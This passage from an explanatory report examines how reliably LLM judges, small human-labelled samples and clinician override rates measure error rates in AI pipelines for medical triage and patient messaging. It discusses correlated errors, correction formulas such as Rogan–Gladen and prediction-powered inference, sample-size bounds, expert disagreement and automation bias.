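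Asking one judge the same question repeatedly comes close to this case. Zhang and Martinez collected ten ratings per item from each of their judges, with three different prompts. If the correlation between two ratings of the same item is ρ, then *N* ratings carry as much information as

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. On one of their two datasets, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. At a correlation of 0.5, even a hundred ratings would be worth less than two.

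A model of the Dawid–Skene type that assumed independent ratings underestimated the judge's total error in all 42 combinations of judge, prompt and dataset. None of its 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate contained the value calculated from human labels. After a parameter was added for correlation between ratings, 90% of the intervals on one dataset contained that value, but the improved model requires at least five ratings per item.

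Different models also share mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested pairs of 15 open models on true and false claims from five datasets. They call it false agreement when both models accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate of false agreement is

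*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two judges each accept 10% of wrong records and their errors are independent, both would accept 1% of wrong records. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, that rises to 1% + 2.7% = 3.7%, so 37 of every 1,000 wrong records would pass both judges instead of 10.

The models in the study tended to answer "true" too often, and both models in a pair accepted 30.2% of the false claims. After Gorbett and colleagues adjusted the cut-offs to correct for this, the rate fell to 13.3%. If the models' errors were independent, the rate would be 9.3%, so correlation accounts for the other 4.0 points. Making the models more accurate would therefore help at least as much as making their errors more independent.

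Teams often choose a judge from a different model family, hoping it will make different errors. The study tested this with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to tell from a model's internal activations whether a claim is true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, false agreement was slightly higher across families than within them. False agreement for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so measuring a particular pair is much more useful than checking who made the models. Adding more judges may not help much either. Gorbett and colleagues cite a study by Kohli in which a panel of nine leading models gave only about two votes' worth of independent information.

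They also checked whether the Dawid–Skene method would have revealed the problem. Two models can't both accept a false claim more often than the better one does alone, so the lower of their two estimated error rates should be a ceiling on false agreement. Measured false agreement exceeded this ceiling for 51 of 78 model pairs on film reviews, 39 of 105 on a test of whether one text implies another, 33 of 91 on yes/no questions about a passage, and 9 of 105 on simple factual statements. In each of those 132 cases, the method had underestimated at least one model's error rate. The ceiling held in the other 247 cases, but a team without labels couldn't tell in which cases it had failed.

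### Contradictions that reveal shared errors

Some shared errors can be found without labels. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of statements of which exactly one had to be true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72." A model that accepts both statements must be wrong about one of them, so two models that each accept both must share an error.

In the worked example, two models jointly accept the false statement in 10 of 100 pairs. In 6 of those, both also accept the true statement, so the contradiction is visible. In the other 4, both reject the true statement, so their answers are consistent and nothing distinguishes them from correct ones. The check therefore shows only that false agreement is at least 6%, although the actual rate is 10%.

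A hospital could ask each of two judges separately whether a letter justifies an urgent appointment and whether it doesn't. In the experiments, after the correction for answering "true" too often, this kind of check found 30% to 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset. It can show that a pair of judges is unsafe to rely on, but a low count doesn't show that the pair is safe. The statements also have to be exact opposites, which is harder to arrange for a whole triage record than for two numbers.

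### What can still be bounded

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) shows that a team that drops the independence assumption altogether can conclude nothing about the true rate without outside information about the models' accuracy. Any true rate between 0% and 100% is compatible with any set of answers, even unanimous ones, because the answers might be unrelated to the truth. Adding more models or prompts doesn't change this. Assuming that the models lean towards the truth doesn't help either, since the lean could be zero.

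Minimum values for a judge's sensitivity and specificity do help. If the sensitivity is at least *a*, the specificity is at least *b*, and the judge accepts a share *w* of the records, then the share of correct records, θ, satisfies

(*w* + *b* − 1)/*b* ≤ θ ≤ *w*/*a*

The upper limit holds because the judge accepts at least a share *a* of the correct records, so *w* can't be less than *a*θ. The lower limit holds because the judge accepts at most every correct record and a share 1 − *b* of the wrong ones. For the judge at the start of this section, with *w* = 0.895, *a* = 0.95 and *b* = 0.6, the share of correct records is between 82.5% and 94.2%, a range that includes the true value of 90%.

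Chen and colleagues applied this to 1,000 text responses, 65% of which experts had found toxic. Three models from 2023 had labelled them:

| Model | Responses flagged | Toxic responses flagged | Harmless responses passed | Limits on the toxic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 56.2% | 79.5% | 87.1% | 49.7% to 70.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 48.3% | 66.2% | 84.9% | 39.1% to 73.0% |
| Claude-2 | 27.2% | 34.5% | 86.3% | 15.6% to 78.9% |

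A majority vote would have put the toxic share at 48%, far below the true 65%. The limits all contain the true share, but adding the two weaker models to GPT-4 doesn't change the limits. Allowing for chance in the measured accuracies widens them to 46.8% and 74.4%.

The models' errors in the same data were far from independent. If they had missed toxic responses independently, all three would have missed about 4.5% of them (0.205 × 0.338 × 0.655), but all three missed 14.2%. If they had wrongly flagged harmless responses independently, all three would have flagged about 0.3% of them, but all three flagged 4.3%.

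The limits also depend on whether a team records which models flagged each response. If it records only how many did, the limits widen from 49.7–70.7% to 34.8–73.1%, because a vote from Claude-2 then counts as much as one from GPT-4. Saving each model's answer under its name requires almost nothing extra.

Limits more than 20 points apart are no use to a hospital that needs to know whether the error rate is below 5%. A more accurate judge gives much narrower limits. If its sensitivity and specificity are both at least 99% and it accepts 95% of the records, the share of correct records is between 94.9% and 96.0%. But people have to establish those minimums, and the judge has to perform as well on this month's letters as it did on the ones they checked.

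### A design for safety-critical text

Clegg and colleagues propose combining several weighted measures, grading errors by their clinical context and calling in a person when evaluators disagree. They built a prototype around an imaginary clinic that assesses patients' risks before surgery. One LLM agent plays the anaesthetist and writes a risk summary. Others play specialists, such as a cardiologist, and write their own. An LLM judge then compares the anaesthetist's summary with each specialist's on five measures:

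| Measure | Weight | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of risks | 30% | How many of the specialist's risks does the summary include? |
| Critical items | 30% | Does it include the risks on a list of safety rules? |
| Correctness and specificity | 20% | Is it accurate and precise? |
| Priorities | 10% | Does it rank the risks in a similar order? |
| Actions | 10% | Does it recommend similar precautions? |

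A total of 90 or more counts as high agreement, 70 to 89 as medium and 40 to 69 as low. Missing one major safety rule caps the score for critical items at 0.40. Even with that cap, a summary that misses one of ten risks, a critical one, but is otherwise perfect scores 27 + 12 + 20 + 10 + 10 = 79, which is still medium. So the design also caps the total at 69 and sends the case to a person. This second cap works like the hard limit on missed emergencies.

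But comparing the agents' answers helps only if one of them finds the risk. If the anaesthetist agent and the specialist agent both overlook the patient's old bleomycin treatment, they may agree on everything else and get a high score. Clegg and colleagues acknowledge that such an error would go undetected. The study of shared errors suggests that this could happen often. In its tests, disagreement between two models exposed on average only about two-fifths of the false claims that the better model accepted. Those claims came from public test sets, not patient records, so the share could be quite different here, but the result is a reason not to treat agreement as proof that no risk was missed.

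Building the prototype exposed problems that would be easy to miss on paper. The LLM that helped write the scoring rules described coverage as a simple ratio, but the prompt it produced left out that formula and included an instruction to "penalise" inaccuracies without specifying by how much. The specificity measure could lower a summary's score for saying "low oxygen" without a number, and so trigger an unnecessary review, even though an anaesthetist would know what to do. The anaesthetist agent rewrote "arterial oxygen saturation" as "SpO₂", so the judge has to match the two terms to the same risk before it can count anything. The agents also handled long instructions poorly, so the team had to shorten most of the specialists' profiles.

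These are good reasons for the team's recommendation to do the arithmetic in ordinary code and make every score traceable to evidence. Making the scores traceable took work, because reviewers found it hard to match the quoted passages to the summaries.

The prototype doesn't show that the design makes patients safer. Clegg and colleagues chose not to report how often the judge caught an error or how often the anaesthetist agent missed something critical, because the figures would depend on the model. Their case for weighted measures and review triggered by disagreement is therefore an argument about what evidence a safety claim would need. A hospital could start collecting that evidence by counting, in records with known risks such as past bleomycin treatment, how often the anaesthetist agent misses the risk, how often the specialist agent misses the same one, and how many of those cases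 reach a person.

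## How far does a small human-labelled sample go?

Once people have labelled a few hundred records, a team can measure how often its judge is wrong and use the result to correct the judge's score on thousands of others. The corrected score's margin of error depends mostly on the number of human labels. If the judge is weak, that margin can be so wide that the team would get a better estimate from the labels alone.

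### Correcting the judge's score

The records a judge accepts are a mix of correct ones and wrong ones that it fails to catch. If θ is the share of all records that are correct, the share that the judge accepts is

*p* = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (*p* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM judges. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 accepts 78% of the records. The corrected accuracy is (0.78 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.48 / 0.6, or 80%.

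This judge's score is two points too low, but the same judge would overstate the accuracy of a worse pipeline:

| True accuracy | Share the judge accepts |
|---|---|
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 80% | 78% |
| 90% | 84% |

When 75% of records are correct, the judge wrongly rejects as many records (0.75 × 0.1) as it wrongly accepts (0.25 × 0.3), so its score matches the true accuracy. At lower accuracy it wrongly accepts more than it wrongly rejects, which makes the score too high, and at higher accuracy the score is too low. The judge also understates improvements. If a pipeline's accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, the judge's score rises by only six points.

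The formula can give impossible estimates. If this judge accepted 93% of the records, the corrected accuracy would be 105%. This can happen by chance in a small sample, but it may also mean the judge's error rates have changed since people measured them.

The same method works for more than two categories, using the judge's full confusion matrix. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that underuses the extremes of a six-point scale. It put about 40 of 1,000 items in the lowest category, where 50 belonged, and the correction raised the estimate to 54. A judge like this would undercount emergencies in triage, and a hospital could correct the count only if it had enough labelled emergencies to measure how the judge classifies them.

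### How uncertain is the corrected score?

If *s* is the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² *c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₀ + θ² *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] / (*s* + *c* − 1)²

Here *n* is the number of records that only the judge has rated, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of human-labelled records that are wrong and correct, respectively. The 95% interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of this variance in each direction. Lee and colleagues' recommended interval also includes minor adjustments for small samples.

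In the example, suppose the judge has rated 10,000 records and people have labelled 100 wrong records and 100 correct ones. The corrected accuracy is 80% plus or minus 8.5 points. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the 200 labels, so having the judge rate another million records would hardly narrow the interval. Most of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of the judge's sensitivity, because most of the records are correct. Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the labels would give 66 to wrong records and 134 to correct ones, which would reduce the margin to 7.8 points.

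A team can't tell which records are correct until someone labels them. It could label records at random until it has enough of each kind, but it shouldn't choose them by the judge's verdict, because that would distort the measured error rates. Here, a random sample of 200 records would include about 40 wrong ones and 160 correct ones, and its margin of 7.9 points would be nearly as good as that of the best split.

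Lee and colleagues report that about 200 labels, split equally between correct and incorrect records, give an interval less than 10 points wide when this judge accepts 30% of the records. But their published formula gives a width of about 13 points for that sample, and getting below 10 takes about 180 labels of each kind. The case is also unusual, because a judge with a specificity of 0.7 accepts 30% of the records when every record is wrong. The corrected accuracy is therefore zero, and the interval can extend only upwards. For a pipeline that is 80% accurate, an interval 10 points wide would take about 600 labels.

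The interval is reliable when its assumptions hold. In simulations with 1,000 judged records and 200 labelled ones, Lee and colleagues found that it contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, whatever that accuracy was. An interval calculated from the judge's raw score almost never contained it, except where the judge's two kinds of error cancelled out.

But the 200 human labels could also have been used to estimate the accuracy without a judge. If they come from a random sample and 80% of the records are correct, the margin of error is 5.5 points, smaller than the 7.9 points from the correction. Under Lee and colleagues' formula, if a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, the correction can't beat the labels alone unless both exceed about 85%, whatever the pipeline's accuracy. For a pipeline that is 95% accurate, both must exceed about 96%.

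None of the seven judges tested met the condition on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. Even GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use the labels differently. Their method doesn't need the judge's sensitivity or specificity. It starts with the judge's average on all the records and adds the average difference between the human labels and the judge's verdicts on the labelled ones:

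estimate = judge's average on all records + (human average − judge's average on labelled records)

Suppose the judge accepts 78% of 10,000 records. In a random sample of 200 other records, people accept 158 (79%) and the judge accepts 154 (77%). The estimated share that people would accept is then 78% + (79% − 77%) = 80%. Survey statisticians have long used this calculation, called the difference estimator.

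The method reduces uncertainty when the judge rarely disagrees with people about individual records. In this sample, the judge might reject 16 correct records and accept 12 wrong ones. Its average would then differ from the human average by only two points, but the 28 disagreements would make that difference uncertain.

A refinement called PPI++ reduces the judge's influence when its verdicts are less informative:

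estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on all records − judge's average on labelled records)

With λ at 0, this uses only the human labels. With λ at 1, it is the original method. The value that minimises the variance in the example is about 0.55, which gives an estimate of about 79.6%. The standard formulas give these margins of error for 200 random labels, 10,000 judged records and a true accuracy of 80%:

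| Method | Judge with sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.7 | Judge with 0.95 for both |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±5.5 points | ±5.5 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±7.9 | ±3.5 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±5.2 | ±3.2 |
| PPI++ | ±4.5 | ±2.9 |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that this order holds for any imperfect judge that is better than chance, provided the samples are large and the labelled records are chosen at random. In their simulations, when a judge was right 60% of the time on both correct and wrong answers, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the PPI++ intervals.

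Another test of the methods used votes from Chatbot Arena on three pairs of models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 acted as judges, and the methods could use a random 10% of the human votes. The 90% intervals from Rogan–Gladen were 76 to 96 points wide, which rules out almost nothing. Those from PPI++ and two similar methods were 27 to 30 points wide. Applying the usual formula to the 41 to 49 human votes alone gives intervals about 24 to 26 points wide, so these judges seem to have added no useful information.

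Eyre and Madras (2024) found in *Regression for the Mean* that, with few labels, PPI++ can give a worse estimate than the labels alone. In theory the best λ can't make the estimate worse, but a team has to estimate λ from the same small sample. *No Free Lunch* (2025) similarly reports that PPI++ depends heavily on the labelled sample even when the number of judged records is unlimited.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses scarce labels to calculate ranges for the judge's error rates. It then estimates those rates and the failure rate together, keeping the judge's rates within the ranges. This accepts some bias in return for less random variation. The method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when combined with grouping the records by the judge's confidence. These gains are modest, and the estimates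 can be biased if the ranges are wrong.

### How many labels a judge saves

The value of a judge depends on ρ, the correlation between its verdicts and the human labels. With *n* labels among *N* judged records, PPI++ is about as precise as

*n* / (1 − ρ²(1 − *n*/*N*))

human labels alone. In the table above, ρ² is 0.34 for the weaker judge and 0.73 for the better one. The 200 labels are therefore worth about 300 with the weaker judge and about 700 with the better one.

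Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses the same relationship to plan a study's sample sizes. If ρ² is 0.7, 65 human labels and 2,000 judge ratings are as precise as 200 human labels. Adding more judge ratings can't reduce the number of human labels needed for that precision below 200 × (1 − 0.7) = 60. A team needs a pilot study to estimate ρ², and if that estimate is too high, the main study will have too few human labels.

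Judges are also better at some questions than others. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and LLMs ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Kim calculates that a team can need fewer labels overall if it concentrates them where the judge is weak. The saving was at most about 13% in Kim's examples, and barely 2% when the judge's performance differed only moderately between groups.

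In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) uses simulations to recommend a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use. Arawjo also advises at least 30 labels for each system or condition, and never fewer than 15. These thresholds are meant to make the statistics work, and meeting them isn't enough to show that a pipeline is safe.

Li (2026) found in *Calibrate, Don't Curate* that using a labelled sample to measure how each judge in a panel tends to err can make even weak judges useful. People sometimes discard these judges instead.

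### When the labelled records differ from the live ones

Rogan–Gladen has a real advantage when a pipeline's accuracy changes. It assumes only that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Prediction-powered inference assumes that the average difference between human and judge stays the same, and this usually changes when accuracy does. Suppose a hospital labelled its 200 records in spring, when the pipeline was 80% accurate, and reuses them in autumn:

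| What has changed by autumn | True accuracy | Judge accepts | Rogan–Gladen | Prediction-powered inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| The pipeline has got worse | 50% | 60% | 50% | 62% |
| The judge's specificity has fallen to 0.5 | 80% | 82% | 87% | 84% |

In the second row, Rogan–Gladen gives the right answer and prediction-powered inference is 12 points too high. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. In the third row, the judge's behaviour has changed, perhaps because the clinic has started receiving longer letters. Both methods are now wrong, and Rogan–Gladen is further off because it divides by 0.6, which magnifies the effect of the change.

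Chen and colleagues found Rogan–Gladen less precise, but they used labelled and unlabelled records of the same kind and left cases where the two differ for later work, so the two papers don't contradict each other. A hospital with old labels might prefer Rogan–Gladen, but only if it can show that the judge still makes the same errors. Labelling a new random sample every month avoids most of the problem and lets the hospital use the more precise method.

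### Comparing two versions of a pipeline

If a team has labelled outputs from one model, reusing the judge's error rates from that sample to test whether a new model is better can give badly misleading results, because the judge may make errors at different rates on the new model's outputs. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared the answers of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers. On biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at checking Gemma's answers than Qwen's (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen).

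Using the same error rates for both models, Rogan–Gladen put Gemma 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49). PPI++ with separate labels for each model put Gemma 15 points ahead, which was the right direction but about three times the true difference, and the interval again missed the true value. On mathematics, where the two models were almost equally accurate, the shared correction put Gemma 9 points behind, even though the data hadn't clearly shown that the judge's error rates differed between the models. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with intervals, and making weaker claims when these rates are low or uncertain.

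A judge can agree closely with people and still miss a real improvement. Arawjo built an example in which a student tests whether new instructions make an interview coach's feedback better. The judge rates 60 sessions before and after the change on a scale out of 25, and it tends to give longer text higher scores. Because the new feedback is shorter, the judge's scores barely change (−0.08 points), though the true gain is 1.5 points. The judge's agreement with the human labels is 0.83, which many researchers would consider excellent. Correcting the comparison with 15 human labels for each version gives an estimated gain of 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

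In Arawjo's wider simulations with five-point ratings, false findings from raw judge scores were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. One likely reason is that when a judge's scores have little random noise, even a small consistent bias looks statistically significant.

### Labelling only the suspicious records

All these methods need a labelled sample whose selection the team understands. People often check only the records that look wrong. Suppose a pipeline produces 10,000 records and automatic checks flag 1,000 of them. Reviewers read all 1,000 and find 200 errors. They also read a random 300 of the 9,000 unflagged records and find 6.

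Each of those 300 records represents 30 unflagged ones, so the 6 errors stand for about 180. The correct estimate is 380 errors in 10,000, or 3.8%. There are two easy ways to get it wrong:

| Calculation | Errors | Records | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight the unflagged sample | 200 + 6 × 30 = 380 | 10,000 | 3.8% |
| Pool everything people read | 206 | 1,300 | 15.8% |
| Assume the unflagged records are right | 200 | 10,000 | 2.0% |

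Kim describes the general rule of weighting each labelled record by one divided by its chance of selection. That chance was 1 for flagged records and 1/30 for unflagged ones. Because the team chose these probabilities itself, it can combine the weights with a judge's ratings and get a valid estimate even if the judge is poor.

Weighting can't help if the unflagged records had no chance of selection. If people read only the records that the judge rejected, the labelled set can't contain any wrong records that the judge accepted. The judge's measured specificity would then be 100%, however many wrong records it accepts. Corrections that staff make during normal work have a related problem, because nobody knows how likely each record was to get a close look.

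The 3.8% estimate is also fairly uncertain for 1,300 labels, with a 95% interval of about 2.7% to 5.9%. All of that uncertainty comes from the unflagged records, because the team read every flagged record but only a random sample of 300 of the rest. If the team wanted only to measure the error rate, it could read about 310 flagged records and 990 unflagged ones. The larger unflagged sample would better measure the errors the checks miss and reduce the margin to about 0.9 points, but most of the errors in the flagged group would go uncorrected.

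The team must also keep the labelled sample separate from the records it used to develop the judge. Arawjo warns that adjusting the judge's prompt after reading even a few disagreements can make its error rate lower on those records than elsewhere.

### What can a clean sample prove?

If people check 300 records and find no errors, the error rate could still be above zero. Suppose the true rate is *p*. The chance of finding no errors in *n* independent records is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, set this chance to 5%:

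(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the solution is close to *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the *rule of three*. With 95% confidence, the error rate is below about 3 divided by the number of clean records:

| Clean records | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |

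Checking 30,000 records at two minutes each would take 1,000 hours. If the team found one error, the bound would rise to about 4.7/*n*, and they would need about 47,000 records to support the same claim.

Small samples of urgent patients prove little about a pipeline's error rate. Pipeline B misplaced 2 of 50 urgent patients, or 4%, which is within the hospital's 5% limit. But the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is about 12%, so the hospital can't yet say that B meets the limit. Even if B made no mistakes, the hospital would need to test it on 59 urgent patients to show with 95% confidence that it does. If 5% of letters are urgent, a random sample would need about 1,200 letters to include that many, and a specialist would have to read them all to find the urgent ones.

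The records must be independent. Running 300 letters 100 times each doesn't give 30,000 independent cases, since a pipeline may make the same mistake on a letter every time. Letters from one doctor can also share a layout that the pipeline misreads. Reviewers must also catch the errors. If they notice only 80% of them, the bound on the error rate rises from 3/*n* to 3/(0.8*n*), and supporting a claim of at most 1 error in 10,000 records takes about 37,500 records with no errors found.

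An LLM judge doesn't remove the need for a large human-labelled sample. Suppose a judge accepts 99% of 1,000 records that people have labelled correct. The margin of error on that rate is about 0.6 percentage points, which is 60 times a target error rate of 1 in 10,000. A change in the judge's acceptance rate therefore couldn't show whether the pipeline met the target.

A judge that agrees with people on all 30 labelled records could still disagree with them on up to about 10% of the others, but prediction-powered inference would treat it as perfect and make no correction. Arawjo suggests adding two invented disagreements for each condition, one in each direction, so that the interval allows for some error.

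### What if the experts disagree?

The calculations so far have treated human labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that people either agree or settle their disagreements by a fixed procedure. Roberts's rheumatologists often disagreed before they discussed the letters, so a hospital would first have to decide what counts as a correct label.

In an invented example, four specialists each sort the same 100 letters into categories. They all agree on 50, split three to one on 30, and split two to two on 20. They later agree on a category for every split letter, choosing the majority view on the three-to-one letters. The pipeline matches the specialists on 48 of the 50 unanimous letters. On the three-to-one letters, it matches the majority 20 times and the single dissenter 8 times. On the evenly split letters, it matches one of the two pairs 18 times, and 10 of those answers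 match the category agreed later.

| What counts as right | Pipeline's score |
|---|---|
| Matching the category agreed after discussion | 78% |
| Matching one specialist chosen at random | 74% |
| Matching at least one of the four | 94% |

These scores are all valid, but they measure different things. Agreement after discussion makes sense if the clinic has to follow one triage policy. Matching at least one specialist makes sense if the clinic would accept any category that a competent specialist might choose, though one specialist's careless label could then make a dangerous error count as correct. The team should choose its definition before it sees the scores.

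Labels from one specialist also limit the score a good pipeline can reach. Any two of Roberts's rheumatologists agreed 68.3% of the time, so a pipeline that triaged as they do would score about 68% against the labels of any one of them. Labelling more letters would make that estimate more precise but wouldn't show whether the other 32% were errors or reasonable differences of opinion.

Random mistakes in the labels matter most when the pipeline is good. Suppose 1% of its records are wrong, and reviewers misjudge 5% of the correct records and 5% of the wrong ones. They would mark 4.95% of all records as errors when they are correct and catch 0.95% that are real errors, for a measured error rate of 5.9%. A second reviewer could remove most of the false errors by checking only the 59 records marked as errors in every 1,000, but wouldn't recover the few real errors the first reviewer missed.

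Arawjo recommends using a judge only when people would agree substantially with each other. Otherwise the correction moves the judge's score towards a target the experts disagree on, though it may be possible to choose a different target that avoids this. Roberts's rheumatologists almost always came within one category of each other, so a hospital could use one specialist's labels to estimate how often the pipeline places a patient two or more categories too low. The hospital would still need several specialists to read each letter to measure errors at the boundary between Emergency and the category below it, where being off by one category can be dangerous.

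## What does the rate of human overrides measure?

When a nurse changes a triage record, the software can log the change. A hospital can therefore calculate an override rate, the share of outputs that people change, reject or replace, without paying anyone to label records. This rate can differ from the pipeline's error rate because it also depends on how many errors the reviewers notice and how often they change outputs that were already right.

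### What counts as an override?

In an invented example, nurses review 1,000 triage records. They accept 620 unchanged, fix only the spelling or layout of 300, change a clinical detail in 40, change the urgency category in 30, and replace 10 with their own.

| Definition of an override | Overrides | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any change | 380 | 38% |
| A change to the clinical content, or a replacement | 80 | 8% |
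| A change to the urgency, or a replacement | 40 | 4% |

If any edit counts as an override, the rate can be too high to be useful. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that nearly all the AI-drafted replies clinicians tried needed editing before they could be sent to patients. Some studies instead measure edit distance, the amount of text that changed. But edit distance doesn't show how important a change is. Correcting "50 mg" to "5 mg" removes only one character, while rewriting a greeting changes a lot of text.

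If the output is advice, people can override it by doing nothing. The software then has to infer the override from what they do next, which may not show whether they disagreed with the advice or never saw it.

### Two pipelines with the same override rate

Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong outputs that reviewers override, and *f* the share of right outputs that they override. Then

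override rate = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

The reviewer plays the same role as an LLM judge, with *d* as the specificity and 1 − *f* as the sensitivity. Two invented clinics show how little the total reveals:

| | North clinic | South clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that are wrong | 2% | 10% |
| Wrong outputs that nurses catch | 90% | 45% |
| Right outputs that nurses override | 3% | 0.3% |
| Override rate | 1.8% + 2.9% = 4.7% | 4.5% + 0.3% = 4.8% |
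| Pipeline errors that get through | 0.2% | 5.5% |

The override rates are almost the same, but over 25 times as many pipeline errors get through at South. Without information about *d* and *f*, an override rate of 4.8% is compatible with any error rate. The nurses could be overriding 4.8% of the outputs of a pipeline that is always right, or of one that is always wrong.

The last row equals the residual error rate only if nurses fix every error they catch and their overrides of correct outputs do no harm, for instance because they choose another acceptable category. If every unnecessary override made a correct record wrong, the residual error rate would be 3.1% at North and 5.8% at South. North's nurses would then introduce more errors than they removed, and the clinic would do better to accept the pipeline's 2% error rate.

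A change in the override rate is just as ambiguous. Suppose South's rate falls to 2.5%. The pipeline's error rate may have fallen from 10% to 5%, in which case about 2.8% of records still contain an error after review. Or the error rate may still be 10% and the nurses may have become less careful, catching only 22% of errors, in which case 7.8% of records still contain one.

### Accepted outputs can still be wrong

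Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well doctors catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians each reviewed 18 drafts in a simulation, 4 of which contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors as a misspelt drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a missed warning of a possible blood clot, and a child's diabetic ketoacidosis mistaken for a stomach bug.

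At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each of the four errors. On average, they missed two-thirds of the errors, and only one physician corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% sent the erroneous drafts unedited.

Those figures also show that reviewers can edit a draft without catching its error. For each draft, at least 65% of the physicians missed the error but at most 45% left the text untouched, so at least 20% changed something else and still sent the error. Counting every edit as an override would have given an override rate of 55% to 65% on the erroneous drafts, though the physicians corrected only about a third.

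One possible explanation is *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. A related problem is complacency, in which people pay less attention to a system because it is usually right. Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 sound drafts may have made the physicians less vigilant. In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians said the drafts were trustworthy.

If reviewers become more complacent as a pipeline improves, some of the benefit will be lost. Suppose South's pipeline halves its error rate to 5%, but its nurses start to trust it more and catch 20% of errors instead of 45%. The share of records with an uncaught error would fall only from 5.5% to 4%.

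The study was small, and the researchers chose the errors, so two-thirds isn't a general estimate of how many errors doctors miss. All the doctors worked from AI drafts, so the results can't show how many would have missed the blood clot if they had written the reply themselves. But the results are a good reason not to count an accepted output as correct.

### Unused outputs can still be right

In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, Mandal and colleagues (2025) analysed the activity logs of 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024. The professionals used 19.4% of the AI-drafted replies. Counting the other 80.6% as overrides would make the system look very unreliable.

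Many drafts went unused for reasons that had little to do with errors. The software drafted a reply to every message, but 80% of messages never got a response. Mandal and colleagues call the 19.4% usage rate low, so it probably covers only the messages that got a response. If so, for every 1,000 messages, staff answered 200 and used the draft for about 39. Drafts would then have gone unused for 81% of answered messages, or 96% of all messages.

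Changes to the prompt raised use of the drafts from 12% to 20%, particularly among physicians. Physicians preferred shorter drafts, while support staff preferred more empathetic ones, so people may have rejected accurate drafts because of their length or tone. NYU's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* gives other possible reasons, including a poor fit with how clinicians work and the mental effort of reading a constant stream of drafts.

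Errors can also make drafts not worth using. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 patient-doctor conversations. The researchers concluded that doctors may spend more time correcting an AI draft than writing the reply themselves. A doctor who expects this may ignore every draft, good or bad, in which case the log will not show which ones were wrong.

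### Ignored alerts in Nairobi

At Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, a tool called AI Consult checks clinicians' work by reading their notes during a visit. It shows green for no concerns, yellow for optional advice or red for a safety-critical problem. Clinicians must acknowledge a red alert before they continue, but they can then ignore it.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied the tool at 15 clinics. They report 39,849 visits in total, though the two groups they compared add up to 39,579. A random half of the clinicians had access to the tool. For the others, it ran in "shadow mode", logging the alerts it would have shown without displaying them.

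Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red":

1. A clinician acknowledges a red alert and either changes the record or leaves it as it is.
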